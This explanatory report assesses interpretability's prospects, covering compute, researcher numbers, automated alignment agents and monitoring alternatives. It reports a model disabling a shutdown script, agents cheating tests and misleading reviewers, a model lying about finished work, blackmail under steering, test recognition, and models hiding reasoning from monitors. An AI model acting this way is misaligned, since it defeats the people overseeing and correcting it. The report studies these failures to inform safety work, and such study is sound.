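| Minimal cell | Living cell, 2016 | About 15% of protein-coding genes unexplained in 2026 | 10, unfinished |
| Human genome | Sequence, 2003 | Function of much of it still in dispute in 2026 | 23, unfinished |
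| Worm's nervous system | Wiring diagram, 1986 | Wiring predicted signals poorly in 2023 | 37, unfinished |

If researchers need 13 to 17 years from October 2023, when Anthropic published its first large dictionaries for a language model, they would completely understand such models between 2036 and 2040. At the pace of the worm research, they would get there after 2060. Amodei's estimate of 2030 to 2035 for his "MRI" is 7 to 12 years after October 2023, which is shorter than either finished case in the table. Counted from the 2020 work on image models, his estimate is 10 to 15 years, which overlaps with the time the genetic code took.

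These cases are weak evidence for any particular date. They are a handful of famous examples, and a different selection could give a shorter or longer range. Their milestones are not comparable, and the unfinished cases give only a minimum. Interpretability researchers also have more access than any biologist started with, and Amodei's scan would not need to explain everything in a model. The cases are therefore more relevant to assurance, which may require nearly complete understanding, than to Anthropic's 2027 goal. They count most against Ho's prediction that networks will be fully decoded by 2028, five years after those first dictionaries, because even the genetic code, with only 64 entries, took 13 years.

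## Researchers, compute and access to frontier models

How quickly interpretability researchers can reverse-engineer frontier models depends on how many of them there are, how much compute they have, and whether they can examine the models' internals. Capability research competes for the same people and processors, so interpretability could grow quickly every year and still fall further behind.

### How many people

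There is no public census of interpretability researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not routinely report how many they employ, and their capability teams are just as hard to count.

The available figures are rough estimates. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and only some of them worked on interpretability. Longterm Wiki, a weaker source than most, estimates global spending on interpretability at $50 million to $100 million a year. At an assumed but plausible $400,000 a year per researcher for pay and computing, that would support 125 to 250 people. The spending estimate may be low, since Goodfire alone raised $50 million in April 2025, although a start-up usually spends such a sum over several years.

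Much interpretability research happens outside the large developers. The survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, only one of whom lists an affiliation with a company that trains frontier models. The others work at universities, non-profits and smaller companies. Training programmes bring in more people, some of whom work on a developer's own projects. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, have contributed to several of the auditing and neuron studies described earlier.

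Interpretability is such a small field that one team's choice of method can take up a noticeable share of the world's effort. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of that year, it worked to improve what he calls "pretty mediocre metrics" without knowing whether the work was helping. Staffing within a company can also change quickly, as when Anthropic moved staff to safety work in late 2026.

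### How Anthropic divides its computing

Computing allows a better comparison between the two sides because at least one developer has published a figure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing goes. Such disclosures are rare. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

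Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Interpretability received only part of that, since the figure also includes other safety work such as monitoring and alignment training. The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The company expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down.

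Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety received about 12 per cent of the computing used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12 per cent of all research computing. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6 to 12 per cent went to safety depending on the type of research, which is closer to Mint's version. If Mint is right, safety gets twice its usual share of computing in AI-driven research, but if EconoTimes is right, the figure has no bearing on safety.

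Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Interpretability researchers could rent some of the rest if they had the money.

### What a dictionary for a large model would cost

A university can afford the compute for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on a model with 9 billion weights takes 3,844 H100 hours, which would cost less than $10,000 at $2.50 an hour.

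Outsiders do not know how large the leading closed models are, but some open models have more than a trillion weights. If computing grew in proportion to the weights, a comparable transcoder for a trillion-weight model would take about 427,000 hours and cost $1.1 million. But in Ameisen and colleagues' two estimates, a model with 4.5 times the weights needs 18 times the computing. At that rate, the transcoder would take about 35 million hours and cost some $86 million, close to the estimated yearly worldwide spending on interpretability. Both totals are crude extrapolations, and the number of features a researcher chooses to train could change them a lot. A developer would also have to pay again for each new model, unless an existing transcoder could be adapted cheaply.

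In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models, which are smaller than frontier models. It reported that training the dictionaries took about 15 per cent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. A final training run is only part of a company's research computing, so a developer could perhaps fit a similar effort into a 6 per cent safety budget, but that might leave little for other safety work.

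### What outsiders can open

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers can read and alter every activation in it and train their own probes, dictionaries and verbalisers. Shared dictionaries such as Gemma Scope save them most of the computing. Researchers can also study very large models this way. Cammarata reports that his findings about neurons hold in models with trillions of weights, such as the open-weight Kimi K3.

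Outsiders normally see only the outputs of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. They can't check Anthropic's report that Mythos 5 represented its reckless actions as transgressive unless the company gives them access to the model's activations.

| Access | What researchers can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a closed model | Behavioural tests, including questions to the model | Weights, activations and usually training data |
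| Weights of an open model | Read and alter activations; train any interpretability tool | Usually the training data |
| Open weights and shared dictionaries | Study features without training a dictionary | Models and layers that the dictionaries do not cover |
| A place inside the developer (planned) | Possibly repeat the developer's own analyses on its newest model | Publishing details that the developer redacts |

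In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since, but if it is still a matter of months, open models are good enough for developing methods. They are much less useful for auditing closed models, because many faults come from a particular model's training. Research on Kimi K3, for example, would not have uncovered the badly translated training examples that made Claude answer in Russian.

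Anthropic plans to close part of this gap with embedded evaluators, people from several outside organisations who would work inside the company. With access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of computing spent on safety. If their access extends to activations, they could rerun a probe on a new model, test a dictionary on prompts the company did not choose, or measure a tool's miss rate using faults they planted themselves. Outsiders can currently do none of this. Anthropic also set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

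A recent METR review suggests what this access might look like. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and was free to reach its own conclusions. Anthropic then redacted much of the report. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what had sped up the research could help others go faster. Interpretability findings could raise the same conflict, since a detailed account of how a model computes something might help a competitor build a better one. McCandlish describes the review as separate from the embedded evaluators, so the evaluators' terms may differ.

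Even with generous access, evaluators would need trained people. If the world has only a few hundred interpretability researchers, placing a dozen at each of five developers would take a large fraction of them away from other work.

### Agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents might make up for the shortage of researchers. They already label neurons and features, group the features in a circuit and run entire audits on models with planted problems. Cammarata wants to study neurons and circuits directly and have agents run experiments at scale to test each explanation.

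Developers also have far more agents than the field has people. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If 6 per cent of them worked on safety, matching safety's share of computing, that would be 1,800 agents, though they would not be equivalent to 1,800 researchers. Anthropic rates 26 per cent of its research as led by Claude, meaning that an agent can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the fourth level of a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Anthropic has not rated any of its research as fully autonomous.

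Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do safety research, not only assist with it. In an April 2026 study, it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. The agents scored 0.97 and human researchers 0.23, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production.

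### The August 2026 study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a broader test. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The behaviours included deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying instructions hidden in data.

For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor, received a score, and posted the result to a forum that all five could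 read.

The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests gives about 43 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 63. A method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

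According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The best method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' lead over people is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to submit 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours for an idea and no chance to test or revise it, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour and kept the best. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20 per cent for six people. But Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.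 Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and point out that the best of many noisy scores is biased upwards.

The difference in cost is easier to defend. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Not counting the processors that train the models, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, about what one researcher earned in six and a half hours. Human direction didn't seem to help the agents. In 30 runs that began with one of the human researchers' ideas, they did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

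In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best of them brought the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that audit, so the score probably overstates how well the training would work elsewhere.

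The study aimed to fix behaviour rather than explain it, but the agents borrowed methods from interpretability. They steered the model's activations while it wrote its answers, to produce cleaner training examples against flattery. Many of their methods against jailbreaks edited a direction in the activations that controls whether a model refuses. The agents didn't need a full account of the model to use these tools, and the study offers no evidence that agents could produce one.

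### Would automation speed up both sides equally?

An optimist can argue that interpretability research consists mostly of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, work that AI agents are getting good at. On this view, any AI that speeds up capability research will speed up interpretability too.

If AI speeds up interpretability and capability research equally, it does not change which finishes first. Suppose that, at today's pace, transformative capability is three years away and reliable interpretability is six. If AI doubles the speed of both, transformative capability arrives in one and a half years and reliable interpretability in three. For both to arrive together, interpretability research would have to speed up fourfold while capability research only doubled.

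However, equal speed-ups would make a pause more valuable. If developers stopped capability work for a year while agents continued interpretability research at double speed, the field would gain two years of progress at today's pace. This strengthens the case for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, provided the agents keep working during the pause and people can trust their results.

Automation may also speed up the two sides by different amounts. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of the code became the bottleneck. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

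1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Suppose AI does its share of both capability and interpretability research ten times faster than people would. If it can do 90 per cent of capability research, that research goes 5.3 times faster overall. If people still have to do half of interpretability research, because they must judge the results, it goes only 1.8 times faster. The percentages are invented, but they show why the time people spend checking matters more than how fast the agents are.

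Outside evidence of a speed-up exists only for capability. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which software can grade. Most of the hard questions in interpretability are messier than that.

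### Clear scores and slow experiments

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks with clear grading, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Capability researchers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again. Safety researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests and probes, and must judge how much these reveal about the model.

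Interpretability has scores, but agents could easily learn to exploit them. Chanin found that most of the standard tests for dictionaries are too noisy to separate similar designs, so an agent that tries hundreds of variations will eventually get a high score by luck. In the August study, 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed were agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score.

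Experiments may also become slower. The August study worked because each attempt took half an hour on one processor. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and many long runs may be necessary to see them reliably. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. New or very rare failures are harder still, since there may be no benchmark for the agents to optimise. In the week that Anthropic measured, its safety researchers also had only a small share of the computing.

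### Can people trust what the agents find?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could mislead people even if no agent is trying to. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some are errors that would never occur to a person, such as saving a test of hidden objectives in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Because agents also share weights and training data, they may all make the same mistake. Agreement among a thousand copies of one model that a feature is harmless may therefore be little better evidence than a single copy's opinion.

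Scientists normally correct such errors when later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will work for alignment, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

The agents may also be unreliable in the way that interpretability is supposed to detect. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods that their agents produced. Ten of the 39 cases involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, though some cases fell into more than one category. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. Bowkis and colleagues cite higher rates on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished 29 per cent of the time.

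In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and another copy of the model guarded against cheating by approving the code and reviewing suspicious transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Using many agents together may create further problems, since teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

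### Where AI labour would help most

These objections apply less to interpretability findings that people can easily check. If an agent claims that a model replies in Russian because of faulty training examples, a person can look at the examples. If it claims that a certain phrase triggers bad behaviour, a person can type the phrase. Such problems may take thousands of hours to find but only a few minutes to check, so it hardly matters whether anyone trusts the agent.

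Agents could also work on blind audits, in which people plant the problems and so know the answers. Every week, a red team could hide new behaviours in a set of models, and agents could compete to build tools that find them without flagging clean models. This would give interpretability something like the clear scores that capability researchers have, although the tools might become good at finding planted problems but miss natural ones.

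Some evidence suggests that agents do well at searches of this kind. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated system for attacking its biological weapons safeguards had beaten the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took one to two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. A successful attack is easy to confirm, as a hidden problem would be.

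An agent's report that it searched a model and found nothing is much harder to check. A person would have to repeat the search or know how often the agent misses problems of that kind, and an agent that wanted to protect the model could leave something out. AI labour could therefore speed up work towards useful evidence, and perhaps towards reliable detection of problems that people know how to plant, but do much less for assurance.

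## How developers changed their aims after 2025

Since Amodei set Anthropic's goal for 2027, the interpretability teams at two leading developers have turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar one a year later. Both now put more of their effort into safety problems that current models already have.

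### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had changed their aim. They had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and had made useful discoveries along the way. But they were disappointed by their own and other groups' progress towards that goal, which still felt far out of reach.

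The team's reasons were mostly technical. Dictionaries still failed to reproduce part of the activations, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away. Disabling one part of a network can give misleading results because other parts may take over its function. Networks designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. AI agents were also a problem because most methods explain how a model computes one token, but an agent writes thousands of tokens, picks each one partly at random, and reacts to what its tools return.

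The team's clearest example of its new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers fixed the problem. They compared the model's activations on a prompt saying it was in a test with those on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model took the tests again. It then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

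The method needed only one pair of prompts, and dictionary features did no better. It worked even though the researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model. As with the later experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, the change itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

### How the team chooses problems

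The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well but that researchers often can't test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", a test on current models that should track progress towards the goal, such as suppressing test recognition in a model that already shows it. The team wants success on a proxy task to be convincing enough to change researchers' minds about whether they are closer to the goal.

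Nanda adds that the problem should suit the skills of interpretability researchers, such as working with activations or investigating a puzzling behaviour in depth, and that they should be able to study it on today's models. Once they have chosen a problem, they try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning.

In one case, the simplest methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown did, it always complied, so they did not examine its activations.

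Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. In one project it supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason with its version from before that training. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. They suspected that the earlier version could already do this, but not at the right times. To test this, they had the earlier version write the answers and used the trained one only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

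A proxy task can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

The team also chooses problems based on how much time it thinks it has. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years, meaning between late 2027 and late 2030, because it considers those the most important cases to influence.

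### Evidence against a model, but not proof of its innocence

In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind's team writes that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". The team therefore avoids aims that depend on highly confident explanations, such as proving that a model is aligned.

One of the team's preferred aims is to find out why a model did something harmful. If a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, the developer needs to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", since researchers have to explain one action, not show that nothing harmful exists anywhere in the model.

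The team also counts as interpretability some methods that don't use a model's activations. To find out how much one sentence in a model's written reasoning matters, researchers can have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If, for example, 40 of the first set and 75 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence mattered a great deal. This method can explain a model's behaviour using only its outputs.

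Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. He felt that much of the AI safety field had stopped even trying to solve the whole problem. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A long-time critic thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

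Google DeepMind's team concedes that the first objection may be right, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. The team thinks some researchers should continue with full reverse-engineering, as one bet among several. But it expects too many to choose that work because they find it appealing, so it wants additional researchers to choose something more practical. It denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google.

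### Anthropic's goal for October 2026

Anthropic published part of its aim in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026. One goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a target date of 1 October 2026. It included a promise to assess whether Anthropic's models behaved in line with the constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic would aim to use interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and to test its assessments on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

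Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains the goal's original wording and the company's account of what happened. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's first release. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal "in its current form".

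| Part of the goal | Confidence in February | Anthropic's account in October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Review a sample of training data against the constitution | Moderate | Ran the review, which found nothing that existing checks had missed, and stopped running it routinely |
| Assess each new model's behaviour | High | Reports the results for all assessed models |
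| Use interpretability to add to behavioural methods | Moderate | An important part of the assessments, with evidence in all recent system cards |
| Test the assessments on deliberately misaligned models | High, presumably, since this does not require interpretability | Done and published, but less extensively than intended |

The fourth row is hard to judge. Evidence in every recent system card shows that Anthropic used interpretability regularly, but the goal was for interpretability to add something to behavioural tests. Anthropic did not say how often it had done so, or whether the work was finished before each release. The experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, in which deception rose after researchers suppressed the model's recognition of a test, suggests that Anthropic met the goal at least once, but the weak signals from the Mythos 5 break-ins suggest that it did not always do so.

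Anthropic says it retired the goal to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment, and has promised to publish more. Its roadmap says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. On the day it retired the goal, it added two policy goals with dates, but the only alignment commitment left is to keep the constitution up to date. It still expects to have systematic alignment audits by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The roadmap does not include Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

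### The priorities update of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved much of its effort from trying to fully understand networks to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His main reason was that the company needs interpretability now to explain misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will shape a model.

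This need arises partly because written reasoning is becoming less valuable, and Lindsey wants tools that read activations directly to make up for that loss. The rest comes from real incidents. After a break-in, Anthropic has to establish the cause and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act. The team has put a lot of work into these investigations.

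The team now works on applied projects and basic science. The applied projects cover monitoring for misalignment that models do not express in words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The basic science covers how models think and how they generalise from their training to new situations.

Lindsey's group at Anthropic works less strictly than Google DeepMind's team, which says the group usually explores an interesting question freely and uses a measurable task only at the end, to check its findings. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and they found that it resorted to blackmail more often. If they had searched for whatever change produced the most blackmail, they would have learned nothing about how the model normally behaves. Google DeepMind's team thinks this freedom works well at Anthropic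 partly because Lindsey's researchers are among the first to examine each new model.

Anthropic also continues to improve its general methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of the Jacobian lens. The original averages measurements over many tokens, and some measurements are noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

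### OpenAI's mixed signals

OpenAI's direction is less clear. Its work on weight-sparse models and Leo Gao's defence of complete understanding both belong to the ambitious tradition, though Gao was giving his own opinion. In November 2026, however, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to examine its models' activations, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and check alignment. Their findings will go first to OpenAI's researchers to use for safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

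OpenAI had also discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. During the talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's research on neurons, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion, about four times Goodfire's value in February, and that Goodfire declined. Altman's interest suggests that OpenAI has not given up on interpreting whole networks, even though the work it has arranged with Goodfire is practical.

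### What the changes mean for the 2027 goal

The changes could mean that developers think the goal is out of reach, that they have redefined it, or that more urgent work has displaced the older programme.

Asked whether it is giving up, Google DeepMind's team answers, "In a strictly technical sense yes". It is giving up on complete reverse-engineering and on proving that a model is safe, neither of which the 2027 goal requires. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also attributes the change across the field to disappointing results, in this case from sparse dictionaries, which it says led researchers to abandon the hope of one technique that would explain everything. The blog adds that the field has since begun to feel exciting again.

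Anthropic's stated confidence is stronger evidence about the goal itself. Adding something to behavioural tests counts as no more than useful evidence, and Anthropic was only moderately confident that it could do this by October 2026. It would be odd for the company to be more confident of reaching the next level, reliable detection, within 15 months of that date. But some of its doubt was about whether the work would finish before release, and a tool too slow for that can still be accurate.

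There is less evidence that Anthropic redefined interpretability. If it counted reading a model's written reasoning as interpretability, as Google DeepMind's team does, it could reach its goal more easily, but it would lose the independent check on the model's outputs that Amodei wanted. Anthropic's roadmap treated interpretability separately from other techniques, and Lindsey's monitoring projects focus on what models do not write down.

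Urgent need best explains Anthropic's change, but the 2026 incidents cannot fully explain it. Lindsey says the shift took place over the past year, and in 2025 his group was already helping to audit models before release. Google DeepMind's team announced its change seven months before Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins. The incidents probably strengthened a shift that had already begun, partly because simple methods were working and complete understanding was not getting much closer.

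The shift helps the 2027 goal in one respect, because monitoring for hidden misalignment is much closer to detecting problems than mapping a whole network is. But results that arrive 6 to 18 months after December 2026 will come between June 2027 and June 2028, so some will be late even if "by 2027" means the end of that year. Anthropic would also have to show how many problems its tools miss, which requires extensive tests on models with known faults. Such tests were part of the retired goal, and Anthropic admits it did them less thoroughly than planned.

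## Safety measures that do not depend on interpretability

Interpretability results that arrive in 2027 or 2028 may come too late for the models developers are training now. Developers therefore also rely on measures that do not require looking inside a model. They read what a model writes while it reasons, test how it behaves and watch what its agents do, and they can also slow development.

### Reading what a model writes

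A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch a plan because a transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. At each token, it can take only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. For a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, much as a person needs paper to multiply two large numbers. A long and complicated plan to deceive someone would normally have to be worked out in the text too.

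Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if training has not taught the model to make that reasoning look good. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), says the company tries to avoid this by training on the results of the reasoning without rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Suppose a model writes that the tests are too hard and that it will fake the results, and then does so. Penalising the faked results pushes the model away from faking, but penalising the sentence may teach it to leave out the sentence and go on faking.

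OpenAI hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure. It also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the text.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can replace looking inside the model when a plan is long enough that the model needs to write it down. It also takes little effort, because the monitor reads ordinary text and nobody has to build a new tool for each model. The main drawback is that the developer must give up training the reasoning to be polite or presentable. Pachocki does not claim that the method covers everything, and a model could still act on a harmful tendency that requires no reasoning.

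### More reasoning goes unwritten

The 2026 reports on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. Pachocki gives three causes:

- Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to train on many of those messages, so the pressure to look good comes closer to the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
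- Improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, make models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

Developers will find it hardest to avoid the effect of better pretraining, because the same progress makes models more useful. Better pretraining probably weakens monitoring for short deceptions first. A model might add one false line to a report without writing anything down beforehand, while a plan that takes days to carry out would probably still show up in the text.

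OpenAI has bet more on reading written reasoning than on any other way of checking its alignment work, so its chief scientist has no obvious reason to exaggerate the method's decline. But his essay gives no miss rate, so we can't tell from it how useful the method still is.

Pachocki thinks developers may be able to overcome these problems. One of his hopes is to train monitors that read a network's activations as well as the text. Such a monitor would be partly an interpretability tool, so monitoring, the easiest alternative to interpretability, may come to depend on it.

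### Keeping the text readable

Developers can slow the decline by keeping a model's private reasoning separate from the messages they grade in training. They can also reject architectures that let a model pass long chains of activations from one step to the next without turning them into words, since such a model could work on a problem for hours without leaving any reasoning to read.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has begun to assess major algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. The article doesn't mention a pass mark or any advance that Anthropic has rejected.

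If an unreadable design is more efficient, a developer that refuses to use it will fall behind a rival that adopts it. Refusing such designs would therefore work better as an industry-wide rule than as one company's choice.

Readable reasoning can also be incomplete, as when Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward that led it to give even numbers. Researchers can discover this without examining the model's activations, by changing the reward and seeing whether the answers change, but they first have to suspect that the reward matters.

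### Audits, monitors and layers

A behavioural audit puts a model through many staged situations and grades what it does. An action monitor checks the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the websites it contacts during real work. Monitoring actions has an advantage over reading a model's reasoning, because a model can leave a plan to delete a database out of its reasoning but still has to issue a command to carry it out. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once the model's misleading reasoning was removed from the monitor's input.

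Neither audits nor action monitoring can fully replace interpretability. A model that recognises an audit can behave well until it is over, and so far the best way to check for this has been to alter the model's activations. OpenAI expects audits to become less reliable as models improve. Action monitors can miss harm that an agent spreads over many innocent-looking steps, and they often detect harm only after it has happened. They also produce more alerts than people can read, as Anthropic's already do. Researchers also design protocols for getting useful work from models they do not trust while limiting what those models can do without approval.

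The usual response to these weaknesses is to combine several safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasoning monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful acts, an action monitor 50 per cent and an audit 40 per cent. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, of harmful acts. If the reasoning monitor's rate then drops to 40 per cent because models write down less of their reasoning, all three miss 18 per cent. A probe that independently caught half of the remaining cases would cut this to 9 per cent.

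In practice the safeguards won't fail independently. A model that recognises tests and writes misleading reasoning could get past both the audit and the reasoning monitor, leaving only the action monitor, which misses half. This strengthens Neel Nanda's case for including interpretability among the safeguards even while it is unreliable.

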